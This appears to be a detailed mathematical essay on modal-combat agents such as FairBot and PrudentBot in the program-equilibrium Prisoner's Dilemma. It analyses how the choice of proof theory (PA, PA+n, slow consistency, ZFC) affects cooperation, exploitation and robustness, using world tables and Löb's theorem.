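Searching a consistent theory is not enough to protect FairBot. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, and the FairBot that searches it cooperates successfully with the FairBot over PA+1. But it might also meet a PrudentBot that uses PA for both of its tests. This PrudentBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot.

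| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| Unsound FairBot against this PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| This PrudentBot against the unsound FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |

At world 0 every search succeeds, so all three entries are C. From world 1 on, the unsound FairBot bases its move on what its opponent did at world 0, so it defects against DefectBot, which played D there, and cooperates with PrudentBot, which played C.

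PrudentBot's first test succeeds because the FairBot's row against it is C throughout. Its second test fails because it requires the FairBot to play D against DefectBot at every world, and the FairBot plays C at world 0. PrudentBot therefore defects from world 1 on, so its actual move is D. The FairBot gets 0 and PrudentBot gets 3.

The false axiom lets the FairBot prove, wrongly, that PrudentBot cooperates, because an inconsistent PA would prove both of the sentences PrudentBot searches for. This PrudentBot didn't have to be designed to exploit this FairBot, since it defects against the ordinary FairBot too. In that match the ordinary FairBot also defects and gets 1. PA+¬Con(PA) proves everything PA proves and more, so this is a second case where a stronger theory leaves its user worse off.

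In their 2013 announcement, Barasz and colleagues wrote that a consistent proof system is enough to keep FairBot safe. This is true of the program they described, which searches for proofs only up to a fixed length, as long as its opponent also halts. If the opponent outputs D, the theory can prove this from a step-by-step record of the run, so a proof that the opponent outputs C would make the theory inconsistent. But in a match between modal agents, an opponent can defect because an unlimited proof search fails, and no finite calculation establishes that failure.

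A modal agent's move is by definition a Boolean combination of provability claims, meaning claims of the form "PA proves ψ" joined by "and", "or" and "not". FairBot is therefore safe against every modal agent if its theory proves no false sentence of this kind, even if the theory proves other false sentences of arithmetic.

For a consistent theory that contains PA, the requirement is even simpler. The theory must never prove that a search succeeds when it fails. Suppose the theory proves a false Boolean combination. It can verify every search in the combination that succeeds. If all the other searches failed, the combination would be false, so the theory must prove that at least one of them succeeds. This claim is false because they all fail. A consistent theory can't make the opposite mistake of proving that a search fails when it succeeds, because it could also verify that the search succeeds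 and would then contradict itself.

PA+¬Con(PA) does not meet this requirement, since its extra axiom □⊥ is such a false claim of success. Some other unsound theories do, such as PA with the false axiom that Goodstein's theorem fails. If this theory proved that some failing search succeeds, then PA could prove Goodstein's theorem from the true statement that the search fails. But true statements of that kind are not enough to prove the theorem. Goodstein's sequences take so long to reach 0 that PA would need to prove that a function always has a value even though it grows faster than any function for which PA can already prove this, and adding such statements does not help. So no modal agent can exploit a FairBot that uses this theory, despite its false axiom.

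### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Choosing a different theory does not change this, because every theory that contains PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. People disagree about whether this is a fault. In the 2010 discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, one participant said you want to cooperate with everybody who cooperates with you. Another answered that you can win more by defecting against someone who will cooperate whatever you do.

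Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would prefer to stay at home to avoid infecting your friends. The virus also has a "choice". It could mutate and make you ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it is very unlikely to do so. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. To cooperate in return, you would have to go out and infect your friends, and nobody thinks they have an obligation to a virus to do that.

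Things in the world are not labelled as agents or non-agents. Barasz and colleagues argue that almost anything that seems to pursue a goal, from a virus to a government, could count as a CooperateBot in a suitably constructed game. In their 2013 announcement, they make the same point about rocks, arguing that a rock deserves no concessions just because it happens not to fall on anyone.

They also accept two limits to the argument. If you care enough about the other party's welfare to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. And if a virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, it would not be a CooperateBot, and it might make sense to negotiate with it.

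Arbital lists three goals for a good program: avoiding exploitation, cooperating widely, and exploiting opponents where possible. It criticises FairBot for failing at the third. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one might not consider this a great fault. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* says that cooperating with CooperateBot justifies FairBot's name, because FairBot plays fair rather than to win. But this defence changes the goal of the game. A designer who only wants the highest payoff still loses one unit in every match with CooperateBot.

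Another participant in the 2013 discussion argued, by contrast, that FairBot's tolerance makes cooperation unstable. In a population of FairBots, a mutant CooperateBot does as well as everyone else, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can spread by exploiting them. The participant expected this to end in mutual defection, but thought a population of CliqueBots would be stable because CliqueBots immediately punish any program that differs from them.

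With Critch's payoffs, the first part of this argument is right. A FairBot gets 2 from a FairBot or a CooperateBot, while a DefectBot gets 1 from a FairBot and 3 from a CooperateBot. So a few DefectBots can outscore the FairBots once CooperateBots make up more than half the population. But CooperateBots get nothing from DefectBots, so they do worse than FairBots whenever DefectBots are present, and their numbers fall relative to the FairBots'. Once FairBots outnumber CooperateBots, they score higher than DefectBots again. A population of pure DefectBots isn't stable, since FairBots lose nothing against DefectBots and get 2 from each other. The population gets stuck in defection only if the FairBots die out by chance first, and a new mutation could bring them back.

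One participant defended two programs that exploit CooperateBot. FairBot defects against both, but the participant suggested that FairBot might be at fault. If FairBot's theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so FairBot would cooperate with everyone and the right move would be to defect against it. FairBot cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it defects against programs because of what they would do if the theory were inconsistent. The table represents the inconsistent case as world 0. If a modal agent plays D in world 0, PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.

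The strongest practical reason to cooperate with CooperateBot is that other programs might punish those that exploit it. A participant in the 2013 discussion described a family of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and mutual defection continues at every higher level. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so mutual cooperation follows at every level.

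PrudentBot scores 3 against level 0 and 1 against every other level, while FairBot scores 2 against all of them. FairBot therefore does better if higher-level programs outnumber CooperateBots. One respondent thought CooperateBots occur naturally, and so was willing to defect against the whole family unless the higher levels turned out to be more common.

This also shows a problem with Arbital's statement that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, if that is meant to cover every modal agent. FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets only 1 against a modal agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.

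## Choosing the theory that recognises defection

To get 3 from CooperateBot instead of 2, a program has to defect against it, but the program should still cooperate with FairBot. This is hard because PA can prove that both opponents cooperate with the program. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent cannot distinguish the two if it checks only how the opponent plays against the agent itself. Their solution, PrudentBot, also checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot, which PA is too weak to settle.

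### Why PrudentBot looks for a proof about DefectBot

PrudentBot's rule combines two tests:

[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] and □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D])

The cooperation test, on the left, is the same as FairBot's. The defection test, on the right, succeeds when PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The program searches for proofs in its cooperation theory for the first test and in its defection theory for the second. Prudent(m,n) has cooperation theory PA+m and defection theory PA+n, so the original PrudentBot is Prudent(0,1).

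DefectBot is a natural test opponent because any program that cooperates with it is exploitable by definition. A theory that cannot prove that a program defects against DefectBot therefore cannot prove that the program is unexploitable, as a comment on *Is there only one FairBot* points out.

Modal agents already have access to an oracle, so why require a proof instead of looking up the opponent's actual move against DefectBot? In the 2013 discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one participant proposed TrollDetector, a program that uses the actual move. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when the opponent defects against DefectBot. The participant expected FairBot to cooperate with TrollDetector.

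TrollDetector gets the sucker's payoff against FairBot. It cooperates because FairBot defects against DefectBot. But FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that TrollDetector will cooperate, and to prove that, PA would have to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can't do this, because FairBot's defection depends on the failure of a proof search. Adding FairBot's own test to TrollDetector would protect it from exploitation, but the combined program and FairBot would then both defect, because PA still couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

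PrudentBot avoids this problem by relying on a proof search that succeeds. PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 does. PA can prove that this PA+1 proof exists, because PA can check any proof that exists, even one that uses an axiom PA lacks. FairBot can therefore confirm in PA that it passes PrudentBot's defection test.

### The proof that PrudentBot works

LaVictoire and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that, if PA is sound, PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

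1. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since it never cooperates without a PA proof that its opponent cooperates.
2. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. If PA+1 proved that it defects, PA+1 would be inconsistent, which is impossible if PA is sound. The defection test therefore fails.
3. FairBot passes the defection test, because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check this proof, so PA proves that FairBot passes.
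4. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Since PA proves that FairBot passes the defection test, it also proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot's rule is the same with the names swapped. These are the conditions that hold between two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both programs cooperate.
5. PrudentBot cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot, PrudentBot would need a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that no such proof exists. PrudentBot therefore passes its own defection test, and PA proves that it passes. What remains is that PrudentBot cooperates with itself exactly when PA proves that it does, and Löb's theorem again gives cooperation.

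PrudentBot can test itself in step 5 without circularity. The defection test is about PrudentBot's match with DefectBot, which can be settled first. Only the cooperation test refers back to the match in progress, and Löb's theorem handles that self-reference.

The proof also shows why PrudentBot needs no prior coordination with FairBot. FairBot passes PrudentBot's test because it would defect against DefectBot, even though its code mentions neither DefectBot nor PA+1 and its designer may never have heard of PrudentBot.

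Arbital writes PrudentBot's rule with a single box, as one search in PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that, if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot. Searching for the two proofs separately would give the same result, because PA proves two statements exactly when it proves their conjunction. A designer can therefore build PrudentBot with a proof checker for PA alone.

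### Using PA for both tests

LaVictoire and colleagues warn that a PrudentBot cannot cooperate with itself unless its defection theory is stronger than its cooperation theory. Prudent(0,0), which searches PA for both proofs, fails to cooperate with any modal agent, not just itself.

The reason is the fact behind the UnfairBot example, that a modal agent makes the same move against every opponent at world 0. When a participant in the 2013 discussion asked for a proof about UnfairBot that did not use worlds, another supplied this argument:

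- A modal agent's move is a combination of claims that PA proves various things. If PA is inconsistent, all of these claims are true, so the move does not depend on the opponent. PA can prove this conditional.
- Suppose PA proved that the agent cooperates with one program and defects against another. Then PA would prove that the agent's move does depend on the opponent, and so that PA is consistent.
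- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA proves no such thing, unless it is inconsistent.

Prudent(0,0) cooperates only if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates with Prudent(0,0) and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. By the argument above, no modal agent meets both conditions. For example, CooperateBot meets only the first, and DefectBot meets only the second.

The world table shows how cooperation with FairBot breaks down:

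| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against Prudent(0,0) | C | C | D | D | D |
| Prudent(0,0) against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. The original PrudentBot's defection test starts at world 1, so this cooperation doesn't affect it. Prudent(0,0)'s test includes world 0, so from world 1 on the test fails and Prudent(0,0) defects. FairBot's search for a proof that Prudent(0,0) cooperates therefore fails from world 2 on.

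A PrudentBot that uses PA+1 in both tests does a little better. It cooperates with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, but it still defects against itself. At world 1, its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates succeeds automatically, so PA+1 does not prove that this PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

The result for Prudent(0,0) depends on the opponent being a modal agent. Suppose the opponent instead compares texts and cooperates only with the exact source code of Prudent(0,0). PA can prove by comparing finite strings that this opponent cooperates with Prudent(0,0) and defects against DefectBot, so both of Prudent(0,0)'s tests succeed and the two programs cooperate. But the opponent's designer has to know Prudent(0,0)'s code in advance.

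The original PrudentBot can also lose out against UnfairBot because PA can't prove that searches fail. One participant in the 2013 discussion claimed that UnfairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and another corrected this. UnfairBot cooperates only if PA proves that PrudentBot defects against it. PA would have to prove that one of PrudentBot's two searches fails, but it never proves that any search fails, so UnfairBot defects.

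PrudentBot defects against UnfairBot, but proving this takes PA+2, and UnfairBot searches only for proofs in PA. Both programs therefore defect, and each gets 1. DefectBot gets 3 against UnfairBot because DefectBot's defection is written into its code, so PA can prove it immediately.

### Why nothing weaker than PA+1 is enough

PA+1 assumes one more thing than PA, and a cautious designer might look for a smaller assumption that still allows cooperation with FairBot. There isn't one. FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, as its row in the world table showed. Taking the negation of both sides gives an equivalence that PA proves:

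[FairBot(DefectBot) = D] ↔ ¬□⊥

The right-hand side is the axiom that PA+1 adds to PA. The theories containing PA that prove FairBot defects against DefectBot are therefore exactly those that prove everything PA+1 proves. The statement that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to the same axiom, so PA+1 is also the minimum a PrudentBot needs to cooperate with the original PrudentBot.

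The same-move argument extends this to all modal agents. Take a PrudentBot with cooperation theory PA and a defection theory T that contains PA, and suppose it cooperates with a modal agent X.

1. The cooperation test succeeded, so PA proves that X cooperates with this PrudentBot.
2. If PA is inconsistent, X makes the same move against everyone. By step 1, that move must be C, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency.
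3. PA therefore proves that if PA is inconsistent, X cooperates with DefectBot.
4. The defection test succeeded, so T proves that X defects against DefectBot. Combined with step 3, this means that T proves PA consistent.

So if T does not prove that PA is consistent, this PrudentBot cooperates with no modal agent. Strengthening the defection theory has no effect on these matches until it contains PA+1, at which point cooperation with both FairBot and PrudentBot becomes possible.

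Many theories lie strictly between PA and PA+1. Logicians could already construct some using specially designed self-referential sentences, but Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann (2013), in *Slow consistency*, asked whether any natural ones exist and found examples by weakening the statement that PA is consistent.

Their method starts by dividing PA into stages. Stage n allows induction only for properties that alternate "there is" and "for all" at most n times. Every proof in PA uses finitely many induction axioms, so it belongs to some stage. The method then uses a function F that grows so fast that PA does not prove that F(n) has a value for every n, although F(n) always does. The slow version of PA includes stage n only if F(n) has a value. Since F always has a value, the slow version includes every stage and has the same theorems as PA. PA does not prove that the theorems are the same,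 because it does not prove that F always has a value.

Slow consistency is the statement that the slow version of PA proves no contradiction. It follows from the consistency of PA, but PA does not prove the reverse implication. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) explains this using models, which are number systems that satisfy all of PA's axioms. Some models contain a proof of a contradiction from PA but none from its slow version. PA does not prove slow consistency, so PA plus slow consistency is strictly stronger than PA and strictly weaker than PA+1.

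A designer could add slow consistency repeatedly, each time for the theory just obtained. Freund (2017), in *Slow Reflection*, proved that this produces a hierarchy of exactly ε₀ stages between PA and PA+1, as Friedman and colleagues had conjectured. ε₀ is the infinite ordinal up to which Gentzen used induction to prove PA consistent. Henk and Pakhomov independently obtained the same number. They also found that a small change to the definition reduces it to ω, the length of the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on.

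They then constructed a third version, which needs only two steps and illustrates the threshold most clearly. A PrudentBot whose defection theory is PA plus one step still defects against FairBot and every other modal agent. With two steps, the defection theory is equivalent to PA+1, so the agent becomes the original PrudentBot.

An axiom can be strong enough without mentioning consistency. PA together with Goodstein's theorem proves that PA is consistent, so this theory contains PA+1. A PrudentBot could use it as its defection theory and cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

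The threshold also depends on how opponents describe their own proof searches. Henk and Pakhomov recall Solomon Feferman's alternative definition of provability in PA, which accepts PA's axioms one after another only as long as those accepted so far are consistent together. They always are, so the definition accepts every axiom and gives exactly the same theorems as the usual one. But PA can prove that Feferman's version never yields a contradiction.

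A FairBot that uses Feferman's definition makes the same decision as the usual FairBot whenever both search for a proof of the same sentence. But PA can prove that the Feferman version defects against DefectBot, so this version passes the defection test of Prudent(0,0). Prudent(0,0) then cooperates exactly when PA proves that this FairBot cooperates with it.

Suppose PA proves that the FairBot cooperates. Then Prudent(0,0) cooperates, and a few of PA's axioms are enough to verify this. PA can prove those axioms consistent, so the proof counts under Feferman's definition, and the FairBot cooperates. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if it proves the FairBot cooperates, then the FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the FairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

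This is consistent with the earlier result, because modal agents use the standard definition of provability, written □. It also shows that PrudentBot needs PA+1 because of what PA can prove about an opponent. PA can prove different things about two opponents even when they search for proofs of exactly the same theorems.

### What errors in each theory cost

PrudentBot cooperates only when both tests succeed, so the defection test can never make it cooperate when the cooperation test has failed. As long as the cooperation theory is sound, PrudentBot cannot be exploited and gets at least 1 in every match, whatever is wrong with the defection theory.

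The following payoffs are for PrudentBots that all use PA as their cooperation theory:

| Defection theory | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA, or PA plus slow consistency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PA+1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PA+¬Con(PA) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An inconsistent theory | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An inconsistent defection theory proves every statement, so every opponent passes the defection test. PrudentBot then behaves like FairBot, because its decision depends only on the cooperation test. It gets one unit less against CooperateBot but still can't be exploited.

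The false but consistent theory PA+¬Con(PA) does more damage. It does not prove that PA is consistent, so a PrudentBot that uses it defects against every modal agent, including FairBot and copies of itself. If most opponents are FairBots or PrudentBots, the bot's designer would do better with an inconsistent theory.

A defection theory can also contain PA+1 and still prove falsehoods. Suppose a designer adds to PA+1 the false axiom that PA+1 is inconsistent. Consider an opponent that cooperates if PA+1 is consistent, or if PA proves that the other player cooperates with it. PA+1 is consistent, so this opponent always cooperates, even with DefectBot. But the faulty theory proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, because the theory rules out both conditions for cooperation.

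A PrudentBot with this faulty defection theory cooperates with the opponent and gets 2, while the original defects and gets 3. The error makes PrudentBot fail to recognise a disguised CooperateBot, but it doesn't let a defector exploit PrudentBot.

Errors in the cooperation theory are more serious. If that theory is inconsistent, every opponent passes the cooperation test, and PrudentBot cooperates with exactly those opponents that PA+1 proves will defect against DefectBot. DefectBot is one of them because it defects against everyone, so PrudentBot would cooperate with it and get 0, while still defecting against CooperateBot.

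A consistent but unsound cooperation theory can also lead to the sucker's payoff. Prudent(0,0) exploits both the FairBot that searches PA+¬Con(PA) and the PrudentBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) as its cooperation theory and PA+1 as its defection theory. The defection test does not protect this PrudentBot, because Prudent(0,0) defects against DefectBot and PA+1 proves it.

In the 2013 discussion, someone asked how to begin trying to defeat PrudentBot. Another participant replied that they wouldn't try, because no opponent can do better against it than mutual cooperation. They added that PrudentBot does make mistakes, but only by defecting mutually when mutual cooperation was possible, or by cooperating mutually when it could have exploited its opponent. This is right as long as the cooperation theory is sound.

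The original PrudentBot's defection theory, PA+1, is inconsistent only if PA proves that PA is inconsistent. In that case PA is either inconsistent or unsound, so the cooperation test is already unreliable. The difference in consequences between an inconsistent cooperation theory and an inconsistent defection theory matters more when a designer chooses a defection theory whose consistency is less certain. One participant suggested using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with additional axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist. If those axioms turned out to be inconsistent, a PrudentBot that used them only in its defection test would still be as safe as FairBot.

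## Fitting the two theories to other designers' choices

Two designers can each write an unexploitable PrudentBot, and the two programs can still defect against each other. The original PrudentBot, Prudent(0,1), defects against Prudent(1,2), which uses the next theory up for each of its tests. FairBots don't have this problem, since a FairBot that searches PA cooperates with one that searches PA+100. PrudentBots have it because each one must prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and the theory needed for that proof depends on the other designer's choice.

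### The matching rule

When Prudent(m,n) plays against DefectBot, its defection test succeeds at every world, because PA proves that DefectBot defects against a copy of itself. Prudent(m,n)'s move therefore depends only on whether PA+m proves that DefectBot cooperates. This condition holds automatically at worlds 0 to m and fails from world m + 1 on.

| World | 0 to m | m + 1 | m + 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
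| Prudent(m,n) against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |

So PA+(m+1) proves that Prudent(m,n) defects against DefectBot, and no lower theory in the sequence does. The value of n makes no difference.

Now let Prudent(m,n) play Prudent(m′,n′). Prudent(m,n) searches PA+n for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and by the table this proof exists exactly when n ≥ m′ + 1. Likewise, Prudent(m,n) passes its opponent's defection test exactly when n′ ≥ m + 1.

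If both inequalities hold, both defection tests succeed at every world, so each program's move depends only on its cooperation test, as with a pair of FairBots. Both programs play C at world 0. At each later world, they find only Cs at the worlds they check, so they play C again. Every entry is therefore C, and PA proves that they cooperate.

If n is too small, Prudent(m,n) defects. Its opponent could cooperate only by proving in PA+m′ that Prudent(m,n) cooperates, which is impossible if PA is sound. Both programs therefore defect, and the same happens if n′ is too small. The rule is that Prudent(m,n) and Prudent(m′,n′) cooperate exactly when

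n ≥ m′ + 1 and n′ ≥ m + 1

Patrick LaVictoire stated this rule in 2013, in the online discussion after Barasz and colleagues announced their paper. When asked whether PrudentBots that use theories of different strength would cooperate, he first answered yes, then added the correction that each program's defection theory must be strong enough to prove the other's cooperation theory consistent. For theories in the PA+n sequence, this condition is the same as the two inequalities, because PA+n proves the consistency of PA+m′ exactly when n ≥ m′ + 1.

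The match between Prudent(0,1) and Prudent(1,2) fails on one side only:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent(1,2) against DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| Prudent(0,1) against Prudent(1,2) | C | C | D | D | D |
| Prudent(1,2) against Prudent(0,1) | C | C | C | D | D |

Prudent(0,1) and Prudent(1,2) end up defecting against each other. Prudent(0,1) cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and there is no such proof for Prudent(1,2), which cooperates with DefectBot at world 1. Prudent(0,1) therefore defects from world 2 on. At world 3, Prudent(1,2) checks Prudent(0,1)'s move at world 2 and defects too, even though PA+2 proves that Prudent(0,1) defects against DefectBot.

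Either designer can fix this alone. The designer of Prudent(0,1) can raise the defection theory to PA+2. The designer of Prudent(1,2) has to lower the cooperation theory to PA, because raising the defection theory doesn't help.

Here are the results for five designs, including matches between copies:

| | (0,1) | (1,2) | (0,100) | (99,1000) | (100,1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(0,1)** | C | D | C | D | D |
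| **(1,2)** | D | C | C | D | D |
| **(0,100)** | C | C | C | C | D |
| **(99,1000)** | D | D | C | C | C |
| **(100,1000)** | D | D | D | C | C |

Both programs make the same move in every match, so one letter is enough to record the result. LaVictoire pointed out that Prudent(0,100), for example, cooperates with Prudent(0,1) and Prudent(99,1000). PA+100 is just strong enough to prove that Prudent(99,1000) defects against DefectBot. The same proof for Prudent(100,1000) requires PA+101, so Prudent(0,100) defects against that program.

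Two programs that both cooperate with a third may still defect against each other. Prudent(0,1) and Prudent(99,1000) each cooperate with Prudent(0,100), but Prudent(0,1) would need PA+100 to accept Prudent(99,1000).

### The lowest theory that proves caution

The same calculation works for opponents that are not PrudentBots. The result of a PrudentBot's defection test depends on the lowest theory in the sequence that proves the opponent defects against DefectBot.

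| Program | Lowest theory that proves it defects against DefectBot |
|---|---|
| DefectBot | PA |
| FairBot | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot | PA+1 |
| The program that cooperates when □□[opponent cooperates] | PA+2 |
| FairBot over PA+k | PA+(k+1) |
| Prudent(m,n) | PA+(m+1) |
| CooperateBot | None |

DefectBot comes out lowest because its defection is written into its code. It passes every PrudentBot's defection test and then fails the cooperation test.

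FairBots have no defection test, so only one of the two inequalities applies to them. Prudent(m,n) cooperates with the FairBot over PA+k exactly when n ≥ k + 1, whatever m is. Prudent(0,1) therefore cooperates only with the FairBot over PA, while Prudent(0,100) cooperates with every FairBot over PA through PA+99.

The program with two boxes comes from a 2026 discussion. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot* asked whether FairBot is the only modal agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A commenter who worked on the question with the AI model Claude found that FairBot is the only one among programs without nested boxes, but that there are others if nesting is allowed.

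A rank 0 agent without nested boxes can distinguish only four situations: PA is inconsistent, or PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates, proves that the opponent defects, or proves neither. Choosing a move for each situation fully specifies the agent.

An unexploitable agent has to defect when PA proves that the opponent defects. It also has to defect when PA proves neither, because some defectors are in that position. For instance, a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent always defects, but PA can't prove that it does. This leaves a free choice in the other two situations and so four possible agents:

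| Move if PA is inconsistent | Move if PA is consistent and proves the opponent cooperates | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| D | D | Both defect |
| C | D | Both defect |
| D | C | Both defect |
| C | C | Both cooperate |

The last of these is FairBot. The agent above it differs only by adding the condition that PA is consistent, which is true. But a copy would have to prove this condition in PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

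Nested boxes allow many more candidates. PrudentBot defects against the commenter's first counterexample, the two-box program, even though that program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself.

The commenter also listed the FairBot over PA+1 and the programs with three or more boxes in a row. A program with k boxes plays C against DefectBot at worlds 0 to k − 1, so a PrudentBot needs PA+k to accept it.

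The two-box program and the FairBot over PA+1 treat DefectBot alike but can treat other opponents differently. Suppose the opponent cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, so its row is D at world 0 and C afterwards. The FairBot over PA+1 ignores world 0 and cooperates. The two-box program takes world 0 into account from world 2 on, so it defects. Both programs give the same result on a PrudentBot's defection test, and Prudent(0,2) cooperates with both.

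### Keeping one theory weak and the other strong

In the matching rule, a designer's own m appears only in the condition n′ ≥ m + 1, so lowering m makes it easier for opponents to meet. The designer's own n appears only in n ≥ m′ + 1, and raising it makes more opponents acceptable. The designer loses no partners among the Prudent(m,n) by making either change, so the best choice within this family is m = 0 and a large n.

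LaVictoire recommended in 2013 that a designer submitting a modal agent have it search for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it, and for a proof in PA+N, for some large N, that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues likewise remark that using a much stronger theory for the defection search increases the number of agents PrudentBot could cooperate with, without making it less safe.

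The advice also means that designers need to agree only on PA as the cooperation theory, which is the obvious choice and the one used in the original program. Any two PrudentBots that use PA as their cooperation theory will cooperate if each has a defection theory of at least PA+1, so one designer can choose PA+1 and another PA+1000.

Using PA for cooperation also has a drawback, since PA misses some opponents that cooperate only when a proof search fails. Raising m would catch some of them, but every fixed strength misses others.

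### What a stronger defection theory costs

LaVictoire added that the variant has "not a simple downside". The variant is no less safe, because safety depends only on the cooperation theory, but it is less predictable, as seen in matches with CooperateBot.

Proving that the original PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. For Prudent(0,n), the defection test succeeds automatically at worlds 0 to n, so the proof requires PA+(n+1). For Prudent(0,100), the proof requires PA+101.

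One participant in the 2013 discussion warned that a complicated program is harder for others to trust. Raising n doesn't cause this problem for an opponent that requires proof of cooperation, since PA can check a PA+100 proof as well as a PA+1 proof. A higher n only makes PrudentBot's defections harder to prove.

The loss therefore comes from opponents that reward provable defection. UnfairBot is the simplest of them. Take a version that cooperates exactly when PA+2 proves that the other player defects against it:

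| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent(0,1) against this UnfairBot | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| This UnfairBot against Prudent(0,1) | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Prudent(0,100) against this UnfairBot | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| This UnfairBot against Prudent(0,100) | C | C | C | D | D | D |

UnfairBot cooperates with DefectBot at every world, so it fails both PrudentBots' defection tests. Prudent(0,1)'s test fails from world 2 on, so PA+2 proves that Prudent(0,1) defects. UnfairBot then cooperates, and Prudent(0,1) gets 3. Prudent(0,100)'s test fails only from world 101 on, so Prudent(0,100) plays C at world 2. UnfairBot therefore finds no proof of defection and defects, and Prudent(0,100) gets only 1.

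This loses two units, but few designers would submit a program that rewards players for defecting against it. Barasz and colleagues similarly don't expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally. TrollBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

A more plausible opponent would defect against any program that cooperates with CooperateBot. Its designer might share the worry that a population which tolerates CooperateBots will eventually let DefectBots in. Suppose this opponent cooperates when PA proves that the other program cooperates with it and PA+2 proves that the other program defects against CooperateBot. It cooperates with Prudent(0,1) but defects against Prudent(0,100), because proving that Prudent(0,100) defects against CooperateBot would require PA+101.

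However, this program defects against copies of itself. Its defection against CooperateBot depends on a failed search in PA+2, so proving that it defects requires PA+3, and it fails its own test. Replacing PA+2 with PA+k doesn't help, because the program's defection is then provable only from PA+(k+1). Designers who care about doing well against copies have a reason not to enforce the policy this way.

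A stronger defection theory can also make PrudentBot miss a chance to exploit an opponent. One example is an opponent that cooperates if PA+1 is inconsistent or if PA does not prove that the other player defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so this opponent defects against DefectBot, but proving that it does so takes PA+2 because the proof must show that PA+1 is consistent.

Both PrudentBots can prove in PA that the opponent cooperates with them. Prudent(0,1) can't prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, so it defects and gets 3. The opponent doesn't defect in return, because PA doesn't prove that Prudent(0,1) defects. Prudent(0,100) can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates and gets 2.

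Here the weaker program does better because it misjudges the opponent. Defecting against DefectBot is only a rough sign that a program can't be exploited, and this opponent defects against DefectBot but can still be exploited.

These examples show that a larger n does not improve the score against every opponent, but they do little to weaken LaVictoire's advice for a field of mostly FairBots, PrudentBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. Against those programs, raising n from 1 never lowers the payoff, and it adds one unit whenever an opponent's cooperation theory is too strong for PA+1.

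### Set theory as the defection theory

A designer who follows the advice still has to pick a number, although the 2013 suggestion to use set theory (ZFC) as the defection theory would avoid that choice. *yet more modal combat*, a forum post about a different kind of program, also names an extension of ZFC as a possible strong theory.

ZFC can describe the whole numbers as a completed set and prove that every theorem of PA is true of them, so it can prove that PA is consistent. That makes the extra axiom of PA+1 true, so ZFC can prove that PA+1 is consistent too, and so on up the sequence. A PrudentBot that uses PA for cooperation and ZFC for defection accepts Prudent(m,n) for every m, and Prudent(m,n) accepts it in return whenever n is at least 1.

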